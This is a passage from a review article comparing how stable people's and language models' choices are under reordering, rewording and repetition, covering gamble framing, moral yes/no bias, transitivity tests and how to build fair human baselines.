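| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 2024 | Language, format, wording, labels, surroundings | Correlation between fitted scores | High | 1 | Ten answers per prompt, but no repeat flip rate |
| Jee and Shaw | Four larger models, 2024–2026 | Wording | Rank correlation | 0.84–0.88 | 0 | Yes; 0.83–0.93 between runs of all eight models |
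| *Temporal Preference Concepts* | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 2025 | Order, labels and reward size, with a deadline | Share choosing the payment that comes too late | 47–53% | — | — |
| Lee | Eight mostly small models, 2025–2026 | A new dilemma about the same two values | Share of cases where all five versions agree | 57–69% | 0 | Yes; 1.4–8.3% flips |
| Wang and Zhang | 82 models of mixed age | Description of the voting game | Framing gap | 64.5 points | 0.1 | 20 answers per prompt, reported only as totals |
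| Ajayi and colleagues | 16 models and settings, 2024–2026 | Quality of one option | Share of cases without a dip | 10–80% | 0 | Ten answers per order, but no repeat flip rate |
| Ford and colleagues | Six models, 2024–2026 | Pricing one item or comparing two offers | Reliable reversals | 2–13% | — | Yes; 15 answers per question |

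## What happens when people and models answer the same questions?

Researchers have put only a few of the same questions to both people and conversational language models. On those questions, the models usually change their choices more than people do when researchers swap or reword the options. Models that reason before they answer seem steadier, at least on gambles whose average payoff they can calculate. But in the three comparisons with the fullest data, researchers didn't ask people the same question twice, so we don't know how much of the human variation is noise.

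### The same gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 360 people in the United States and 20 models the same three pairs of gambles:

- a 33% chance of winning 100, or a 34% chance of winning 96;
- an 80% chance of winning 5,000, or 3,500 for certain;
- a 10% chance of winning 7, or a 20% chance of winning 4.

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses. The researchers swapped the order of the options, and sometimes replaced the stated chances with a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They also gave the models three different instructions about explaining their choices. Each model answered all 324 resulting questions ten times at temperature 1, while each person answered six questions.

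The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent who always does so (the leading examples were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For the conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues picked pairs on which people are known to depart from the average payoff. None of the leading models chose much like people. The closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a correlation of 0.42.

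The order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones, and people were closer to the reasoning models. Ge and colleagues scored the effect on each question as the difference between an option's share of choices when it came first and its share when it came second. A model that chooses a gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second scores 0.5.

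The score measures how much an option's share of choices changes between framings, so people who flip in opposite directions cancel each other out. If half of the 360 people always picked the top option and the other half always picked the bottom one, the group would get a perfect score, while a model that always picked the top option would score zero. People's choices were also more evenly split than the models', and two shares near 50% cannot be far apart. The result shows that order effects in people are small or largely cancel out, but it doesn't show which.

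The result for gain–loss framing needs more caution, because winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes. Ge and colleagues' slides on the study give a similar example, in which an 80% chance of winning 5 becomes an 80% chance of losing 5. In the Paris experiment, by contrast, "keep €4" and "lose €6" left people with the same amount of money.

Because the outcomes differ, a consistent respondent should not simply choose the same option in both versions. Ge and colleagues expect the preference to reverse. If p(gain) and p(loss) are the shares choosing a given gamble in the two versions, the score for the pair is

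1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

For the choice between an 80% chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500, different respondents would score as follows:

| Respondent | Takes the gamble to win | Takes the gamble with losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better average | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Avoids risk among gains and seeks it among losses | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 1 |
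| Always takes the certain amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Someone who behaves as prospect theory predicts gets a perfect score. Only a respondent who chooses the safe option both times fails, and that is ordinary caution. A conversational model could have scored badly because it was cautious, and people could have scored well because they showed the usual human pattern or because their choices were evenly split. The finding that people are less sensitive to gain–loss framing than conversational models, and that reasoning models are hardly sensitive at all, is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the same outcome is reworded.

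When histories replaced stated chances, people moved towards the higher average payoff, while all the leading models moved away from it and towards the choices people make. The conversational models moved the most. People also became at least 6% less consistent across orders and framings, which did not happen in any model. But a history can change the substance of a question. A gamble that pays 10% of the time has a 12% chance of paying nothing in 20 rounds, and anyone who sees such a history has good reason to avoid the gamble.

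### Does training in mathematics make models steadier?

Ge and colleagues argue that training in mathematical reasoning is what separates the two groups, since every model with such training fell into the reasoning group and no other model did. Their best evidence comes from three open models that are available both with and without this training. They fitted a prospect-theory formula to each version's choices. One number in the formula, called decisiveness, measures how reliably the model picks the gamble with the higher value under the formula. A decisiveness of zero means the model chooses at random, and the researchers capped the number at 1,000.

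| Model | Stated chances: conversational | Stated chances: reasoning | Histories: conversational | Histories: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 1,000 | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48 | 1,000 | 17 | 913 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 220 | 1,000 | 5 | 702 |

With stated chances, all three reasoning versions reach the cap. With histories, two of them come close to it, but the mathematical version of Qwen2.5 is less decisive than the conversational one. Ge and colleagues warn against treating the fitted values as precise, because changes in several parameters can offset one another, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

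The evidence about which part of the training matters is less clear. Olmo's developers have released versions from several stages of training. The conversational version was trained from the reasoning version after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so it had already received some of the reasoning training and lost part of the effect. Ge and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the difference between the two kinds of model. But the reasoning version's decisiveness on histories of gains was only 22 after that stage, and it reached the cap after the next one, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

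Reasoning models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so the comparison doesn't separate what a model has learned from the benefit of working through the problem. Asking conversational models to explain their choice mathematically was no substitute for this reasoning, since they usually came closer to the higher average payoff when they had to give a one-sentence explanation instead. However, the prompt asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose a letter first and do the arithmetic afterwards.

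Reasoning models may also be so steady on these questions because they do the arithmetic. A model that works out each gamble's average payoff will get the same numbers whichever gamble comes first. This steadiness may not extend to moral choices, such as whether a younger patient should get a kidney before one who has waited longer, because no such calculation can settle them.

### Rewording the same emergency

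The largest gap between people and models comes from an experiment that does reword the same outcomes. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, wrote four scenarios modelled on the disease problem, each with 600 units at risk. A safe option keeps a third of them for certain, and a risky option keeps all or none. The original scenarios are:

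- a disease outbreak, described by how many people each programme saves;
- a reserve fund, described by how many dollars each option preserves;
- a storm, described by how much municipal equipment is lost;
- a wildfire, described by how many hectares of forest are lost.

Six models that don't reason before answering saw each of these four scenarios in its original wording, in two paraphrases, and in a mirrored version that swapped gains and losses. Before choosing, a model could open some of seven cards, up to a set limit, to see further details such as the cost and the worst case. The researchers ran each version 30 times at each card limit, at temperature 1.

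These are the framing gaps in points, counting every topic once in each wording. In every case, the safe option was more popular under gain wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 3 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
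| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The human participants were 198 Penn State University students, who chose how many cards to open, from zero to four. When they opened none or one, they took the safe option in 69% of decisions about gains and 49% of decisions about losses, a gap of 19 points. The gap was −4 points after two or three cards and 6 points after four, and neither differs clearly from zero.

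Chandramouli and Gernand don't compare the students' 19-point gap with the models' gaps of 27 to 79 points, for good reasons. The students never saw the mirrored scenarios, so their gain scenarios were always about people and money, and their loss scenarios were always about equipment and forest. A student who is careful with lives but willing to gamble with municipal equipment would show a gap in the usual direction even if the wording had no effect on her. Every student also saw the two gain scenarios first, so the students' gap may partly reflect boredom or practice, whereas the models started a new conversation every time.

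The figure of 19 points also depends on who chose to read. Students opened at most one card in 28% of decisions about gains but in 54% of decisions about losses, so the two shares come from different mixtures of students. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger (2014) tracked what people looked at in the disease problem and found no difference in reading between the gain and loss wordings. The drop in reading therefore probably had more to do with the loss scenarios' later position or their topics than with their wording. Counting all 792 decisions avoids this selection and reduces the students' gap to 11 points (67% against 56%), but that count also includes decisions by students who had read every card they were allowed to open.

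A closer comparison uses only the models' answers to the four original scenarios, which link wording and topic in the same way as the student survey. With no cards, every model still had a gap of at least 23 points. The students' gap was 19 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 30, so the least sensitive model may have been no more sensitive than the students. The most sensitive models had gaps well above that range. The comparison is still inexact because the students read one card and the models read none.

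A model's gap also varies with the exact wording. The no-card gap differed by 7 to 50 points between the original scenarios and their paraphrases, depending on the model. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from a single sentence, "400 people will die for certain." GPT-4.1 took the safe option 73% of the time in that scenario and GPT-4o took it 66% of the time, but both took it at least 96.7% of the time in every other scenario. As in the original disease problem, the two versions may not read as exact opposites, and Chandramouli and Gernand add that the models may know the textbook problem from their training data.

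Students and models both seemed less sensitive to wording after reading more, but this similarity may be superficial. Most of the cards give reasons against the gamble, so they could push a model towards the safe option without making it less sensitive to wording. Among the students, two statistical methods gave only weak evidence that the effect of loss wording varied with how much they had read (p = 0.03 and p = 0.06).

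Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models, partly because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to gain–loss framing. That finding comes from comparing wins with losses, so neither study tested whether reasoning models resist a rewording that affects people.

### Approving and opposing

A respondent who approves of an action should say "yes" when asked whether she approves of it and "no" when asked whether she opposes it. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put such pairs of questions about moral dilemmas to language models. Huang (2026) reports in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* that the models gave the same answer to both questions far more often than human sensitivity to framing would suggest, and continued to do so when asked repeatedly. This is the clearest report that models are less consistent than people on moral questions.

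However, a model that contradicts itself by answering "no" to both questions may favour the word "no", favour whichever answer comes last, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. Huang separated these causes by changing one thing at a time, across 1.35 million answers that ten recent models gave to 20 dilemmas. Some prompts put "no" before "yes", and some replaced both words with neutral labels such as A and B.

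Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias in the ordinary test. It endorsed a course of action 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". The words "yes" and "no" accounted for 70 of those points and the position of the answers for 21. When Huang used neutral labels, the model had no clear tendency to affirm or reject, so its contradictions had very little to do with morality.

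GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, showed the opposite pattern. Without reasoning, it had a gap of 8 points in the ordinary test, too small to distinguish from zero. But with neutral labels, its bias towards affirming whatever the question proposed was 42% of the largest possible. An experimenter who gave people and models only the ordinary yes/no questions would conclude that Luna was one of the most consistent respondents.

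Huang did not run this test on people. The study includes people's average choices on the same dilemmas only for context, so it cannot show whether people's yes/no contradictions have the same causes. Huang avoided the problem in models by letting them state a decision in their own words and having another model classify it. Two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the statements that both scored.

Other researchers had already found that the format of the answer can distort comparisons with people. Huang cites Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), among others, as showing that models' answers change with wording, order or labels even when the logical content stays the same. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined earlier work on how well models' moral judgements match people's. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough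 to shift the models' answers, and they conclude that the earlier findings do not hold up.

Even when people and models read identical text, the letters labelling the options can influence only the models. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet exactly the wording, options and rating scale that people had received in earlier studies. The researchers knew that models can favour an option because of its position or letter, but they kept the format for the main comparison because people had seen it. When a model declined to answer, they prompted it again to choose one of the options, which forced the choice more than the original question did.

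Some comparisons use "framing" in a different sense. *A moral Turing test* reports that two versions of GPT-3.5 reproduced a moral framing effect found in people, using dilemmas that 30 people also answered. In this effect, respondents are less willing to push a man off a footbridge to save others than to sacrifice someone in a less personal way. These are different acts, so it is not contradictory to accept one and reject the other. The result shows that the models shared a human moral distinction, but not that they were as stable as people.

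### Reviewing the same papers

Another way to measure consistency is to check, without rewording anything, whether a judge always weighs the same considerations in the same way. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) uses reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Humans, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B reviewed the same papers, with about 27,800 reviews of each kind. Each review rates a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and gives an overall score from 1 to 10.

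For each kind of reviewer, Kitch and Shah looked for the rule that best predicts the overall score from the three ratings, requiring only that a better rating never lowers the predicted score. The error that remains under this rule measures how inconsistently the reviewers turn their ratings into an overall score.

| Reviewer | Average squared error | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.6 |
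| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.139 | 1.1 |
| People | 1.251 | 1.1 |

GPT-4o seems much more consistent than people, but the human figure combines thousands of reviews by people who may disagree about what makes a good paper. Even if each reviewer followed a fixed rule, differences between their rules would produce an error for the group. Kitch and Shah estimate that nearly 16% of decisions at the 2026 conference would change if all reviewers combined their ratings in the same way. GPT-4o also used a narrower range of ratings than people did, and a reviewer who gives every paper nearly the same score is easy to predict even without firm standards.

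Llama's result is more surprising because its scores scatter almost as much as those of the whole human group, even though a single model's error cannot come from differences of opinion between reviewers. Its scores may reflect qualities that the three ratings leave out, as people's scores may too. But on this evidence, replacing many reviewers with one model does not guarantee a more consistent standard.

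These are also scores for single papers rather than pairwise choices, and no reviewer in the comparison assessed the same paper twice. They show how closely the overall scores follow the ratings, but a reviewer could follow a rule perfectly and still rate the same paper quite differently on another day.

### What one answer per person leaves unknown

Changing how a question is presented usually affected models more than people. Conversational models were more sensitive to the order of gambles and to yes/no wording in moral dilemmas, and probably to how gains and losses were described. Models often look steadier than people when the same question is repeated exactly. In separate studies, models flipped about 1 to 8% of the time on films and value dilemmas, while people flipped 10 to 29% of the time on gambles. But these studies asked different questions, and none of the three main comparisons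 measured repeat flips in both groups.

| Study | People | Answers per person to each question | Answers per model to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 360 | 1 | 10 |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | 198 | 1 | 30 |

The repeated answers show how noisy the models were. GPT-4.1, for example, chose the safe option in every run under gain wording when it had no cards, so its repeat flip rate in those runs was zero. The students chose the safe option in 67% of their decisions about gains, which fits any repeat flip rate from zero to 44%, depending on how much of the split comes from differences between students.

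## Should one model be compared with one person or with a crowd?

Researchers should compare a model with individual people to find out whether it changes its choices unusually often. A crowd's combined choices can contradict each other even when every member is consistent, and its totals can stay the same while its members change their answers. But researchers usually compare models with figures from crowds in which each person answers each question only once.

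### How consistent people make an inconsistent crowd

Take again the three kidney patients P, Q and R, who differ in years of life gained, dependents and waiting time. Suppose that three doctors each care about only one of these features:

| What the doctor cares about | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained | P, Q, R |
| Dependents | R, P, Q |
| Waiting time | Q, R, P |

Each doctor's choices fit a single ranking, and no doctor ever changes an answer. But if they vote, P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two to one. The arithmetic is the same as for the earlier respondent who always chose the patient ahead on two of three features. Chawla and colleagues trace the observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. Condorcet formalised it in 1785 as the voting paradox.

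Pooling can also show flips when no individual changed their answer. If a researcher mixes the doctors' answers on P and Q and draws one at random, twice, the two answers will disagree 44% of the time, even though every doctor gives the same answer each time. Pooling can hide real flips as well. In the Berlin data, the more popular lottery hardly ever changed, although many individuals switched.

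### Does a single model behave like a crowd?

Chawla and colleagues tested whether one model's choices could come from a single noisy ranking. Seven open-weight models each compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars. The models saw all 1,225 pairs per task in both orders and in four wordings, two of which began with a role (such as "You are a professional comedian").

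The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, the rule behind the earlier example with 70% and 80%. If a respondent picks i over j and j over k at least half the time each, she must pick i over k at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The average shortfall from this rule is

D = (1/|T|) × Σ max( max(p(i,j), p(j,k)) − p(i,k), 0 )

where p(i,j) is the share of times the model picks i over j. T is the set of all triples of items, each listed from the item that wins most often to the one that wins least often. If a model picks i over j 70% of the time, j over k 80% and i over k only 65%, the triple adds 0.15 to the sum.

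Even a respondent with one ranking will show some shortfall, because a limited number of answers gives only rough percentages. Chawla and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the single ranking that fitted best, and the real shortfall was larger than the simulated one in nearly every case. Pooling the wordings and orders might have created these contradictions, as pooling the doctors did, but the excess remained when the researchers repeated the test within each combination of wording and order. On the moral dilemmas, the median excess ranged from 2.6 percentage points for GPT-OSS 20B to 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B. On city populations, Qwen 3.6 35B's excess was only 0.02 points, which is statistically detectable but negligible.

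Chawla and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single ranking can explain the data, whatever the noise, because the rule holds only if the noise is equally large for every option. Suppose that A, B and C have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 for A and B but 3 for C. The respondent will pick A over B 99% of the time, B over C 63% and A over C only 75%, which is 24 points less than the rule requires, even though the respondent has a single ranking. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* allows such unequal noise, so a shortfall alone doesn't refute that model. But unequal noise cannot produce a cycle in which each option beats the next more than half the time, such as GPT-OSS 20B's cycle with the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

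### Counting the rankings

Chawla and colleagues explain the contradictions with a mixture of rankings. For each question, the model draws ranking k with probability π(k). It then picks i over j with probability

α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(−(θ(i,k) − θ(j,k))))

where θ(i,k) is the score of item i in ranking k, and α(k) is the chance that the model ignores the scores and tosses a coin. With one ranking and no coin tosses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

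The effective number of rankings is exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)), where π(k) is the weight of ranking k. It equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 3 if three rankings share it equally. Weights of 59%, 26% and 15% give about 2.6.

| Respondent | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
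| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| People, pooled | 2.57 | — | — | — |

An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

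The scores are not precise to two decimal places. Chawla and colleagues allowed at most five rankings, and their method became less reliable on artificial data with five, so DeepSeek-R1's score of 4.89 mostly means it reached the limit. A score of 1 doesn't guarantee coherence. Gemma 4 31B has one ranking on the moral dilemmas, but its choices still violate strong stochastic transitivity 3.3 points more than expected from noise.

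A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B has about three rankings of US cities by population, a question with a correct answer. Denver, the 19th-largest city, comes third out of 50 in two of them and 41st in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and attribute the rankings on moral dilemmas to a plurality of values, but the effective number of rankings can't be used to distinguish the two.

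The human figure of 2.57 describes a population. It comes from Moral Machine votes added up for each pair, so nothing links one person's answers to each other. Of the three rankings, the one with 59% of the weight protects children and pregnant women, and the one with 26% protects doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. Each person's effective number would be 1 if everyone always followed one ranking, and 2.57 if everyone mixed all three in the same proportions as the crowd. A typical person lies somewhere in that range, so we can't tell from these data whether Gemma 3 12B (1.93) or OLMo 3 7B (2.43) is more divided than a typical person. The four models above 2.57 do seem more divided, as far as such rough counts can be trusted. Gemma 4 31B is at the minimum of 1, so it can't be more divided than a typical person.

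### Testing one person at a time

Psychologists have looked for cycles in individuals since Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that he could produce them predictably. One of his sets has five gambles:

| Gamble | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |

Someone who ignores small differences in the chances will pick A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, each time for the larger prize. But she will pick E over A, because 11/24 is clearly better than 7/24.

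A common test for such cycles is weak stochastic transitivity. It requires that a person who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object in *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) that a person can fail this test without having an intransitive preference. Suppose a single doctor follows each of the three rankings of kidney patients a third of the time. She picks P over Q, Q over R and R over P two thirds of the time each, so she fails the test even though each of her answers follows a transitive ranking.

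They therefore ask whether any mixture of rankings could produce a person's choices. The condition for three options is

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

A ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so no mixture of rankings can average more than two. The doctor reaches exactly 2 and passes. Someone who makes each choice in the cycle 90% of the time reaches 2.7 and fails. With five options, only about 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities stay within this limit for every triple, so passing is informative. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the data sets fit transitive preferences. Chawla and colleagues did not apply this limit to their models, although every mixture they propose must satisfy it.

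In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) applied the condition to 43 people, 13 of whom had damage to a part of the frontal lobe involved in judging value. Everyone chose between pairs of artworks, chocolate bars or gambles, five of each, and saw every pair 15 times. People failed only five or six of the 129 tests (the published counts differ), about as many as chance could produce. None of the 13 patients failed, although their choices were noisier than those of healthy participants. On other pairs, shown only once, the patients contradicted their own overall ranking in 9.9% of choices and healthy people in 5.7%. Counting contradictions among single answers would have made the patients wrongly appear less rational, because their choices were noisier.

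Researchers still dispute how transitive people are. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questions the assumption that people draw a new ranking for every choice. Someone who remembers her earlier answers may use one ranking for a whole session. The assumption suits a language model better when each question is asked in a new conversation, because nothing carries over from the last one. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals predictably violate weak stochastic transitivity, though a person who switches among three rankings can violate it too.

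Stronger evidence for cycles comes from Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, who designed lotteries around a mathematical paradox. Take three lotteries that each pay one of three equally likely prizes:

- £2, £4 or £9;
- £1, £6 or £8;
- £3, £5 or £7.

All three lotteries pay £5 on average. The top lottery pays more than the middle one in five cases out of nine, the middle one pays more than the bottom one equally often, and the bottom one pays more than the top one equally often. Anyone who always takes the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. With lotteries designed this way, Butler and Pogrebna found that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they allowed for random but transitive choice. How transitive people appear therefore depends on the options they are offered.

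### The same tests on language models

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave Tversky's gambles and two similar sets to ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They wrote the chances and prizes in six formats and asked about each pair 20 times per format, half in each order. They found substantial evidence of a violation in only 11 of 600 tests of weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition. All 11 came from versions tuned for chat or for following instructions, including seven from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

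A model with no preference can also pass these tests. If it always answers "1", it picks each gamble half the time once both orders are pooled, and choice rates of 50% satisfy both conditions.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (2026), the same researchers judged 20 open models more harshly, writing that the models violated transitivity far more often than people did on these gambles. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. The researchers used each model's exact probabilities and failed a set of five gambles if any of its ten triples broke the rule by any amount. In tests on people, a violation counts only if it is too large to be due to chance. At a temperature of 1, about a quarter of the sets failed weak stochastic transitivity, but only 330 of the 6,000 triples (5.5%) formed a cycle. Two thirds of those cycles ran in the direction Tversky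 described.

### Which comparison answers which question

| Model's answers | Human answers | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One model, many samples of each question | One person, asked each question many times | Does the model change its answers more often than a person? |
| One model at temperature 0, in several framings | One person's most frequent answer in each framing | Does reframing change which option the respondent favours? |
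| One model, many samples of each question | Many people, one answer each | Does the model's range of answers match the range of opinion? |
| One model playing many personas | Many people, one answer each | Can the model imitate a population? |
| Many models, one vote each | Many people, one answer each | Do models differ from one another as much as people do? |

A model's answer at temperature 0 is equivalent to the answer a person gives most often when asked the same question many times, such as the most frequent of the eight choices that Loomes and Pogrebna recorded. A single human answer includes noise that temperature 0 removes.

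Repeated samples from one model don't represent a crowd well. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that such models tend to repeat the same answer, even when the temperature is changed. The error against human survey data fell by more than half when the models were asked to describe how people's answers vary. *BehaviorBench* (2026) likewise reports that most general-purpose models came closer to the human distribution when they stated it than when researchers built it from samples. But the same repetition may make a model very stable when it is treated as one person.

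Matching a crowd's range of opinion can conflict with being as consistent as one person. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that a model that samples from the range of human opinion will still state one opinion with full confidence in any one conversation. If it matched the 53 to 47 split on the kidney patients, it would change its answer on about half of all repeats, far more often than the people who produced that split.

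When a model answers as several personas, its answers vary between personas as well as between repeated runs of the same persona. *Beyond Averages* (2026) had models answer as 52 shoppers under 12 promotional offers, five times each, and combined the runs to test whether the simulated crowd bought like the real one. Measuring how consistent each simulated shopper was would have required keeping that shopper's five runs separate.

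*The One-Word Census* (2026) compares 105 models with US students who named examples of categories such as fruit. With one vote per model, the most popular answer got 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the students'. This suggests that models resemble one another more than people do, but a model's agreement with other models doesn't show whether it would give the same answer if asked again.

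Even comparing one model with one person is inexact, because people remember their earlier choices. When Song and colleagues showed twelve of their models the last ten choices each had made, the models passed an average of 11.1 out of 30 tests of weak stochastic transitivity, down from 22.7. These were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so larger ones may be less affected. But the drop shows that a model in a fresh conversation has an easier task than a person halfway through a long session.

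People also differ too much in stability, as the kidney study showed, for their average to represent a typical person. Reporting the share of people who are less stable than the model is more informative. Running the model more often doesn't add respondents to its side of the comparison. Thirty runs of GPT-4.1 give a precise estimate of that model's stability but little information about how much models differ.

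## What would a fair human baseline look like?

In a fair baseline, people answer the same items as the model, in the same framings and about as many times, and the researcher scores both sides in the same way. None of the three main comparisons between people and models has one, because none measured both how often people change their answers to a repeated question and how often models do. Repeating the questions would fix that, but people remember their earlier answers, get tired and drop out. Models also refuse some questions, and others may be in their training data.

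### Memory, tiredness and learning

People can remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent than a model that receives every question in a new conversation. In the larger part of the kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues hid the six repeated pairs among 46 random ones in every session and changed the layout between showings. Changing the layout also reframes the question, so the model should get the same disguised repeats, and both people and the model should also get some repeats that are identical to the original.

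Researchers can also ask the model all the questions in one conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. The results may be very different. Song and colleagues' models passed far fewer transitivity tests when they could see their last ten choices. Which version is fairer depends on what the model is for. A chatbot that answers thousands of separate users is like a person who never remembers their earlier answers, while an agent that works on one task for hours is more like a person in a long session.

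Tiredness makes people look less steady, and models don't get tired. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends showing each participant the questions in a random or balanced order, and running a small pilot to check that the task isn't more taxing than intended. The student survey on emergencies didn't balance the order, since every student saw the scenarios about gains first. Learning usually has the opposite effect to tiredness, making people steadier from one round to the next, so researchers should report flip rates by round as well as overall.

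The order of the showings also affects excess flips. Suppose a researcher shows each pair four times, twice in framing 1 and twice in framing 2. In the order 1, 1, 2, 2, the repeats are one round apart and the reframings are two rounds apart on average, so anything that changes with time adds more to the reframing flip rate. In the order 1, 2, 1, 2, the repeats are farther apart than the reframings, so it adds more to the repeat flip rate. If the researcher uses all six possible orders equally often, repeats and reframings are both one and two-thirds rounds apart on average.

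### Missing people and missing answers

Boerstler and colleagues kept 19 of the 30 people they recruited for the smaller part of the kidney study, and 52 of the 82 they recruited for the larger part. They removed anyone who had answered fewer than half of the 600 questions, and dropped every session in which a participant failed an attention check by giving the kidney to a patient who would lose years of life from it. All the participants had done at least 50 tasks on Prolific, an online pool of survey takers, with an approval rating of at least 98%. The baseline therefore describes people who are unusually reliable at taking surveys.

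These exclusions could matter a good deal. On the contested pairs, the 52 people departed from their own more frequent answer about 13% of the time. Including the other 30 would have raised the average to about 23% if they had answered at random, or lowered it to about 8% if they had never changed an answer. Boerstler and colleagues also removed extremely slow answers, which probably excluded some departures, because people took longer when they departed from their usual choice.

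Researchers will have to exclude some participants, since random clicks don't show how stable human preferences are. But they can set the exclusion rule in advance and publish the results with and without the excluded people. The rule should rely on catch questions with an obvious answer and never on the repeated pairs, because dropping people who contradict themselves would guarantee a stable baseline. Researchers should give the model the same catch questions and apply the same exclusion rule to its answers.

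Models also leave gaps in the data by refusing to answer. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments on open language models. One asks respondents to divide points between members of two groups that differ only in something trivial, such as their taste in paintings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B refused 10 to 24% of the time, depending on the version of the task. When the prompt began with a one-sentence description of a personality, it refused less than 5% of the time. The remaining answers are therefore a different selection in each condition, and a difference between conditions may come from the refusals alone. Bose nearly missed this because the software checked for refusals written with straight apostrophes. The model used curly ones, so the software at first counted its refusals as formatting errors.

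Researchers should count refusals as a separate outcome and report the flip rate with upper and lower bounds. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs in two framings, refuses at least once on 24 of them, and flips on 10 of the other 76. Its flip rate is 13% among the pairs it answered, but between 10% and 34% among all 100, depending on how many of the 24 would have flipped had it answered both times. Human participants should also be able to decline, or researchers will be comparing people's forced answers with the model's voluntary ones.

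### Indifference and close pairs

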